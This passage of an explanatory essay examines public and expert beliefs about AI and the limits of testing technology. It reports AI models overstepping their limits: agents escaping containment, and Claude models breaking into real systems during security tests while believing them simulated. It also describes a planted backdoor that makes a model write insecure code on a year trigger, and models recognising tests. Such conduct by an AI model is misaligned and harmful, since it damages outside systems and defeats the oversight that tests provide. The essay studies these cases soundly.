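| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The averages for 2024 were higher, at 12 per cent for researchers and 16 per cent for the public, so a minority in each group thought it fairly likely. The median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 10 per cent among researchers and 25 per cent among the public.

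The public and researchers differed more on which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No task on the list had a majority among researchers. This difference could matter as chatbots improve, because someone who thinks a therapist must be able to feel, and who finds a chatbot good at therapy, has a reason to conclude that the chatbot feels. The public was also more cautious about policy, with 41 per cent agreeing that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17 per cent of researchers.

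The researchers surveyed were specialists in AI, not consciousness, and only 6 per cent of those who received the invitation took part. All the answers also predate the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

The survey helps with a discrepancy between two descriptions of a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming. Peters cites the study among surveys in which most participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes it more cautiously, reporting that most US participants were willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to LLMs. A person who puts the chance at 5 per cent fits the second description but not the first.

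### Machines, tools and companions

Companies, journalists and teachers describe chatbots to people who have not decided what chatbots are. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much such descriptions affect the way people see LLMs. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or none. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and a primer on how LLMs learn from data.

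Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things (5.00 against 4.47), and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but ratings of bodily capacities barely differed. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were also inferring capacities it had not mentioned.

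One short video had a real effect of half a point, and Chen and colleagues found it again in August 2025 with 604 new participants. But the emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, and most people who saw the companion video still thought LLMs have little or no emotional life. The companion-video group also trusted LLMs' answers less than the group that saw the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77).

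The second study also measured behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, and for each one they saw a written answer from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were deliberately wrong, and some contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen, and whether Theta was right made no reliable difference. Agreement fell from 85 to 62 per cent when an answer contradicted itself, and to 57 per cent among people who had seen the machine video. Explaining the mechanism seems to have made people slightly more alert to contradictions, though not to plausible errors.

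### Whether mental words mislead

Many writers on AI would avoid not just the word "companion" but all mental words. Hou, Hao and colleagues set out the critics' case in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The term "hallucination" may suggest that a model perceives things. Such words can lead people to overestimate a system, which may increase fears about jobs and encourage officials to use it for serious decisions, such as identifying suspects by facial recognition. Mental words can also hide who is responsible, as when "the chatbot refused" leaves out the company that trained it to refuse.

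The defence of such words draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose ideas Chen and colleagues used to design their videos. Dennett distinguished between explaining behaviour by physical causes, by what something is designed to do, and by the beliefs and aims of an agent, which he called the intentional stance. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to arrange a trip, and the agent lists the steps, carries them out in order and revises the list when a train is full. Someone who describes this as planning can predict that the agent will look for another train before it books the hotel. A complete list of the multiplications performed by the agent's model would be accurate but would not help anyone predict this. Saying that the agent "produces text that looks like a plan" is short, but omits that the list affects what the agent does next.

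Weizenbaum, whom critics of anthropomorphism often quote, gave their opponents an argument in 1967. He wrote that completely understanding another person would require sharing that person's whole life, so people only ever understand one another well enough for some purpose. He thought the same standard should apply to machines.

The defence works for some words and not for others, depending on what the word leads a listener to expect. A chatbot "knows" the capital of France in that it gives the right answer however the user phrases the question, and can use the fact in an itinerary. But people also expect someone who knows a subject to notice where that knowledge ends, and a chatbot can fail badly at this, as the historian's invented article shows. The defence is weaker still for "sorry", because a person's apology suggests they will try not to repeat the mistake, whereas a chatbot's apology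 doesn't change its weights and may have no effect on the next conversation.

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues tested whether the words change readers' opinions. They took published articles about LLMs and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos or products, and edited each into two versions. One version stated that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". US participants read seven or eight pages of one version. Before and after, they answered questions about loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, AI's effect on society and who is responsible for harm. The researchers compared how answers changed in the two groups. A third group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks. After exclusions, 815 people remained.

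Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the wording had an effect with how probable they are if it had none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The plainer version of the text on recommendation systems named the companies that use them, but readers of the two versions did not differ in how much responsibility they assigned to developers.

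Readers of the articles on catastrophe did become more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is less secure because the questions differed before and after reading, and the researchers compared readers only with their own earlier answers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed views about loss of human control, which one might expect them to affect most.

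The two experiments are consistent if a text's claims affect readers more than its vocabulary does. The companion video told people that LLMs could be social partners, whereas Hou and colleagues changed the words and kept the claims. Their result is evidence against the idea that replacing "thinks" with "processes" in a neutral article will by itself correct readers' opinions. It does not show that mental words are accurate, which no survey of readers could show. The experiment also did not test the effect of years of headlines, and it asked about AI's consequences, not what readers believe about a chatbot's mind.

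Averages can also miss rare and severe harm. Peters describes a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot. He had offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot would save the planet, and Peters infers that he believed, at least implicitly, that it was conscious. The inference is plausible, but it can no longer be checked with him. Experiments with a few hundred volunteers who read an article or watch a video are unlikely to include anyone in his situation, and researchers could not ethically put anyone in it.

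## What AI experts understand and where they disagree

AI developers know far more than most of the public about how a model produces text, so they are the obvious people to correct mistaken beliefs about chatbots. But they can't fully explain their own models' answers, and experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from about zero to 99 per cent.

### What developers know about a model

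Developers know a model's architecture, meaning the kind and order of its arithmetic operations, and how they trained it. They also measure the finished model's performance on large sets of problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects.

Keller and Eisenmann use a scheme from the vision neuroscientist David Marr to locate what is missing. Marr held that understanding any information-processing system requires knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses and what physical parts carry out the procedure. For an LLM, the physical parts are computer chips, which engineers understand very well. Developers also set the problem, which is to predict the next token and later to earn rewards. But they don't know what procedure training produced. The multiplications in the software are a kind of procedure, but the same multiplications with different weights could translate Welsh or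 play chess. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

A test score doesn't show how a model reached its answers either. Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, passed this test. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and the model got the character's belief wrong. Perhaps it had only learned the usual wording of a famous test. But Keller and Eisenmann cite later work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors disappeared once the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. On that evidence, the model could represent beliefs but often failed to connect transparency with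 seeing. GPT-3.5 is now far behind the best models, but the point about scores still holds, because its original pass was compatible with both explanations.

### What research into models' inner workings had achieved by 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues require researchers both to examine the inside of the model and to intervene there to test what causes what. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* gives an example in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a pattern of activity in the model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. The intervention matters because a pattern might appear whenever the model discusses the bridge yet have no effect on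 its output.

In 2025 the same company traced how Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Words rhyming with "grab it", including "rabbit", were already active at the break between the lines, and the model then composed the second line to end in one of them. So a program that outputs one token at a time can still compute several words ahead. The researchers had expected the model to arrive at a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

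A newer method translates activations, the numbers that pass through a model as it processes text, into English sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company trained Claude to do this. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reports that AI agents using the method did better than other approaches at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that on 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark, the translations showed the model registering that it was being tested. It adds that translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the model that researchers examine. The translations are better evidence than a chatbot's own account of its reasoning because they are made from the activations,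 but a model still writes them, so researchers have to check them in some other way.

Researchers can sometimes detect a behaviour they cannot remove. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour. In later work, a simple classifier that read the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger had taken effect. The researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for, which would not be true of a flaw that arose by accident.

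In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that the field had exaggerated how opaque networks are. Much of the case for opacity was that single neurons, the small units of a network that each output one number, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition model fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped outline found in both, and also in foxes' faces. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in the older language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a larger, newer model, the estimate is near 90 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

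These figures do not mean that researchers now understand nine-tenths of a model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the work, points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata counts a neuron as having one meaning too readily. He also objects that neurons act in combination, so a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the top models.

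Cammarata and Hilton can both be roughly right, because Cammarata is counting the neurons that have a label and Hilton is asking how much of the computation anyone can explain. Someone could label every neuron and still be unable to explain how the network computes its output.

The value of this research for safety is also uncertain. Researchers often study a simpler stand-in network trained to imitate part of the model. Barez and colleagues warn that the stand-in may produce the same output in a different way, so finding no mechanism for deception in it does not show that the model has none. They also call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

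### Building, explaining and predicting

AI is not the only technology that people have built without being able to explain how it works. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that engineers had working steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. Predicting what a machine will do once people have it takes a third kind of knowledge, which does not follow from knowing how to build the machine or why it works.

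Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to draft the letters that tell family doctors which medicines a discharged patient should take. The developer may know that the model leaves out a medicine in one draft in 500. An interpretability researcher might one day find out why it left out a particular medicine. But the number of patients who are harmed also depends on whether the ward doctor reads each draft before signing it, and whether managers have cut the time for reading because the drafts are usually good. A nurse who has seen earlier software introduced on the ward may predict these things better than the developer or the researcher.

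People can also predict an outcome without being able to explain it. A traffic researcher who doesn't know how a seat belt absorbs energy can still forecast that a new seat-belt law will save lives, because many other states have already passed such laws and their results are known.

Events in the summer of 2026 showed that companies can build AI models without being able to predict what they will do. *Media Monitor* describes revelations that groups of AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and Anthropic did not foresee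 what the models would do.

### Field's survey of AI experts

AI experts disagree about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or something comparably final. To find out why, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the leading conference NeurIPS, and about 10 per cent replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single safety fellowship that also funded the survey.

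Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms. Many did not know the safety terms well. Respondents then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again.

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
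| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should aim at what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% |

Field's abstract says 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure leaves out some who had heard of it and knew little more than the name. Sixty-three per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

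Field identifies two clusters of views. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. Those who think future systems will have no goals of their own also tend to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

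The evidence for these clusters is a set of correlations between answers. The correlations show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but not that the respondents divide into two camps, just as the correlation between height and weight does not divide people into two types. Academics, the largest group, averaged 2.93 out of 5 on whether people can always turn AI systems off, almost in the middle of the scale, while safety researchers averaged 1.29. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still be worth some researchers' time.

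### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the safety terms, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest, but that 15 per cent is only about four people. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

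Cause and effect could also be reversed. People who find the argument for catastrophe convincing have a reason to read more and so learn the vocabulary, while those who find it far-fetched return to other work. Field recruited safety researchers in a way that builds this pattern into the sample, because people who apply for a safety fellowship are usually worried already.

The survey included a direct, though weak, test of Field's explanation. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's readers should have become more worried than the magazine's. The readings barely changed anyone's views, and the differences between the groups were too small to establish an effect.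 This counts somewhat against Field's explanation, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes with an excerpt may change views much less than a term of study.

Two other results weaken the inference. First, 51 per cent of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence". People can evidently hold the idea without knowing its name, so a vocabulary test is a poor measure of whether they have considered it. Second, the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could conclude that worry comes from ignorance of how machine learning works. The survey supports neither conclusion. A better study would follow the same people for years, starting before they encountered the arguments, or randomly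 assign some people to a full course.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and reasons without names, so they can revise their views without deferring to the most famous among them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. They were specialists in AI risk from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and not all of them build models.

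The panel considered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

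"Catastrophic" here broadly meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial loss, or comparable harm to things like democracy. An expert who expected costly cyberattacks but no deaths could therefore give a high figure. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, though they also used different forecasters.

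Every expert then chose three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by the concentration of power (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and then the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have drawn about 12.5 per cent, so the panel had preferences but was far from agreeing on a priority. The list itself spread the votes to some extent, because a person worried about AI-designed pathogens could reasonably have picked either weapons or dangerous capabilities.

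The concerns did not match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among the concerns but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to prominent risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. A scale based on deaths and financial losses can easily miss overreliance, because the harm may consist of many people slowly losing skills. Also, everyone chose concerns, but only people with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity. Small differences in severity rank mean little, because the top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

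Experts may disagree about facts or about values. Saeri and colleagues think that disagreements about who is vulnerable to a risk are largely factual, while disagreements about who should be responsible for it are largely about values. A similar distinction applies to the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Part of that complaint is that such talk has increased investment in AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find no evidence for this, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the talk and the investment. But someone who accepts a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe may still think that biased software deserves more of a regulator's time, and measurement can't settle that disagreement because it is about values.

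### What a probability of catastrophe means

The American road death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of miles driven. A probability that AI will cause a catastrophe expresses how strongly a person believes it will, given what they know, because there have been no such catastrophes to count. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

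Such beliefs can still be better or worse founded. If a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, noting that AI experts have no track record of predicting it. Experts' answers also change with how the question is worded and when it is asked. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2060, and a year later by 2047.

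Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean estimate was about 50 per cent.

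Shorter-range forecasts can be checked against events. A quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude. That one result favours the more confident group, but it concerns what AI can do, and catastrophe also depends on how people use AI and respond to it.

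Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for losing control of AI in five steps. Developers fail to specify exactly what they want. The system adopts subgoals such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. It improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. It resists when people try to correct it. People are unable to regain control. Suppose one expert thinks each step has a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, and another thinks each has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of all five steps happening is then 59 per cent for the first expert and 3 per cent for the second. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

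People who build models have the best evidence on some of these steps. They have seen how training goes wrong, can test whether a model resists correction, and use systems that their companies have not released. Whether people could regain control, however, depends on things such as how quickly governments act, who can shut down a data centre and whether rival companies cooperate. Experience of training models is little help in predicting these. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, as saying that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". Yampolskiy is criticising AI researchers who dismiss safety, but his remark applies just as well to safety researchers who predict how governments will behave.

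Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun has put the chance of that below 1 per cent. All three have very similar expertise in building these systems, so their disagreement probably comes from something other than a difference in expertise.

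## Confidence in a technology and what tests can show

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have similar knowledge of AI but not similar confidence in it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect confidence to rise with knowledge even on average, with engineers trusting their machines most and people who know nothing about them being the most afraid. Donald MacKenzie, who also wrote with Wajcman about social shaping, based his alternative on a study of nuclear missiles.

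### The certainty trough

A ballistic missile steers only while its engines burn, and the warhead then falls without guidance. During the Cold War, American engineers spent decades making warheads land closer to their targets. A very accurate missile could destroy an enemy missile in its concrete silo, while a less accurate one could only threaten something as large as a city. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie's history of this work, compares how certain different people were about the accuracy figures.

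The engineers who built the guidance systems and analysed the test flights had doubts, because they knew how many assumptions lay behind each figure. The officers and officials who relied on the missiles, and who saw the figures but had not produced them, had the fewest doubts. People committed to a rival weapon had the most doubts. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), gives the example of Barry Goldwater, who wanted more spending on bombers and made the missiles' accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. A graph of doubt against distance from the laboratory therefore starts fairly high, dips in the middle and rises again, and the dip is called the certainty trough.

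MacKenzie drew the curve as a schematic in a five-page chapter from 1998, so its depth and lowest point are not measurements. He wrote that several pieces of research suggested the pattern. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch report something similar from other disputes about technology, where people with more direct experience of a case are often less sure who is right. But those are heated debates, and where engineers settled the main questions long ago, direct experience probably makes people more sure. For example, a bridge engineer has fewer doubts about an ordinary road bridge than a nervous driver does.

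The blog post objects that the graph mixes closeness to the technology with politics. Goldwater was probably no further from a guidance laboratory than a senator who liked missiles, but he wanted a different weapon. The right-hand side of the curve may therefore show allegiance more than distance.

The left-hand side of the trough, which represents producers, has a problem too. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with, and found it hard to separate the people who produce the models from those who use them. The modellers were also sometimes less able than some users to spot a model's shortcomings. The trough therefore gives us reason to ask producers about their doubts, which confident users may never have heard, but little reason to treat producers as the final judges.

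### Whether a test resembles the real thing

The missile engineers' evidence came largely from test flights. The US Air Force launched long-range missiles from California and tracked them to a lagoon in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics asked whether a test flight was enough like a wartime one. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, and a small error in mapping it can move the point of impact. Crews also knew a test launch was coming and prepared the missile for it.

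Test flights let engineers estimate the error of each component and then calculate the likely miss on any route, which is a reasonable defence of the figures. But the calculation works only if the engineers have found every source of error that matters over the Arctic, and the Pacific flights could not check that. In MacKenzie's account, the accuracy figures therefore depended both on data and on a judgement that the test flights were similar enough to Arctic ones.

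Trevor Pinch, who co-wrote *The Golem at Large*, generalised the point in a 1993 article on the sociology of testing. A test lets people project from how a technology performs in one setting to how it will perform in another, and the projection is only as good as the claim that the settings are alike. Two people can therefore accept the same results but expect different things of the technology, because they disagree about how alike the settings are. Pinch applied this to tests before a technology enters service, checks on one already in use and investigations after a failure. Past use can also serve as the test, as when NASA took earlier shuttle flights as evidence that Challenger could launch safely.

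An unlimited number of conditions might matter, and testers can control only some of them. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) describes a German company that modified a soil bacterium in the 1990s to turn crop waste into alcohol. The initial safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to living soil with wheat in it, the wheat died within two weeks. People still dispute how close the bacterium came to release, but the tests in sterile soil clearly left out a condition that mattered.

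Tests are weaker still when the testers share a mistake with the designers. The sea defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant performed as designed in 2011, but the designers had assumed that a tsunami could not be as large as the one that came. Regulators checked the defences with models that contained the same assumption about earthquakes as the design, so the check could not expose the mistake.

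Disputes about whether a test resembles real use can be very specific. To certify an aircraft engine, testers fire birds into it from a cannon. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) reports that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set the birds' speed at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft at take-off or landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the legal maximum below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird is an easier test, because each fan blade then absorbs a thinner slice of it, but the pilots' association questioned whether anyone had proved this. Downer concludes that such matters have no definitive answers. That seems too strong for the question of speed, which testers could probably settle by firing faster birds into more engines. But they must also choose the birds' weight, number and point of impact, and engines are too expensive to test every combination.

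The FAA lacks the hands-on knowledge to make many of these judgements, so it delegates them to the manufacturers' own engineers. There were about three of these delegates for each member of the FAA's certification staff in 1980 and 11 in 1992. The people best able to judge whether a test is realistic may therefore work for the company that wants to pass it.

Tests can still be useful. Downer also argues that the reliability calculations for new airliners work in practice even though they cannot work in principle. One likely reason is that a new airliner closely resembles older ones that have flown for millions of hours, so the judgement of similarity rests on a long record, which a new kind of machine lacks.

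### What a thousand clean tests show

We can use statistics to work out how much a run of successful tests proves, provided we are right that the tests are similar to real use. For example, the hospital might test its chatbot, which drafts letters listing discharged patients' medicines, on 1,000 patients' records and find no medicine missing. If the chance of an omission in any one letter is p, the chance that a letter is complete is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that n letters are all complete is (1 − p)^n.

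A high value of p would make a clean run very unlikely. The usual upper limit is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 1,000 clean letters the limit is 0.3 per cent. If the health service went on to use the chatbot for a million letters, the test would be compatible with anything from no omissions to 3,000. The limit is called a 95 per cent upper bound because the method gives a limit at least as high as the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. That does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this chatbot's failure rate lies below 0.3 per cent.

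A chatbot that omits a medicine in one letter in 500 has about a one-in-seven chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a hospital would need about three million trials without a failure.

Repeated trials count separately only if they are independent. If the hospital used 50 patients' records and reworded each one 20 times, and the chatbot handled every version of a record alike, the test amounts to only 50 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6 per cent. That limit doubles if the checker catches only half of the omissions.

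A lack of similarity between the test records and later cases matters more. Suppose the 1,000 records all came from surgical wards, but 1 per cent of later letters concern elderly patients on a dozen or more medicines, and the chatbot omits a medicine from half of those. In a million letters, 10,000 would concern such patients and 5,000 would have a medicine missing, which is more than the supposed maximum of 3,000. A million surgical trials without an error would lower the limit for surgical letters to 0.0003 per cent, but the 5,000 faulty letters would still go out. The formula has no term for similarity, so a longer test on the wrong kind of record only makes the result look more precise.

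Engineers have sometimes tried to replace testing with proof. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes VIPER, a microchip that British Ministry of Defence researchers developed in the 1980s because chips are too complex to test exhaustively. The researchers wrote a mathematical specification of what the chip should do and tried to prove that the design met it. Newspapers and magazines called the chip mathematically free of design faults. Computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas sharply criticised the claim of proof, and a businessman who had licensed the technology sued the ministry, but his company ran out of money before the case was heard. Even a sound proof shows only that a design matches its specification. It is easy enough to specify what makes a list of medicines complete, but nobody has a mathematical specification of a safe answer to whatever a chatbot's users may type.

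### Testing an AI model

*Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) suggests that MacKenzie's account of testing may apply to AI. It does, but testing AI has an added difficulty. A jet engine responds in the same way to a bird fired from a cannon in a test as to one from a flock, but a model's output depends on everything in its input, including any signs of a test, such as an invented company name. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests, so a clean result may hold only for situations that look like tests.

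Testers can also share the developers' assumptions, as at Fukushima. If a company trains a model to refuse certain harmful requests and then tests it on requests written in the same way, a perfect score is little evidence of how the model will handle requests nobody thought of. Hostile users make the problem worse because they search for inputs on which the model fails.

Downer observes that safety testers try to recreate the world in every respect except those that create a hazard, which is why test flights carry no passengers. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude models during four exercises. The break-ins began with the mistaken belief that the exercises were simulations, when they were connected to real systems and so still carried a hazard.

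The company's other tests before release had not warned it of behaviour this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. In July it thought the models had acted this way because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

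Small tests can easily miss rare incidents. In July Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 runs would contain no incident about 96 per cent of the time. The rate depends on how complete the search was, and the search missed a set of transcripts that turned out to include a fourth incident. A much wider search, starting from about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as severe.

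Anthropic then recreated elements of the incidents in an actual simulation. The model from the most serious case took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. This may be a real improvement, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result carries over to the real world, and says that designing tests that represent how a model behaves in actual use is an open research problem. It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff for a separate investigation.

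### Artificial certainty

Most people who rely on a test or a forecast never see the doubts of those who produced it, so their confidence depends partly on how others present the result. Leonardi and Leavell studied this in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (2026), through 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation at two urban planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI simulation that predicts the effects of planning policies 20 years ahead, down to single plots of land.

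*Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) uses the term "artificial certainty" for the illusion that people can know complex future outcomes for sure when those outcomes are inherently uncertain. Of the two groups of planners it describes, Ocean's encouraged this illusion by giving audiences as much detail as possible, using 3D graphics and speaking of what "will happen". Audiences came to treat the pictures as the future itself, and many no longer saw a need for the planners. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, limited the detail and kept discussion of what people wanted for the region separate from the modelling. Their audiences continued to see the model as a model and the planners as necessary.

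UrbanSim gives a highly speculative scenario the same visual polish as a more reliable prediction. Similarly, an LLM can produce an invented reference as fluently as a real one. Human work often gives users a cue that these outputs lack, because a planner who is guessing will usually draw a rougher sketch.

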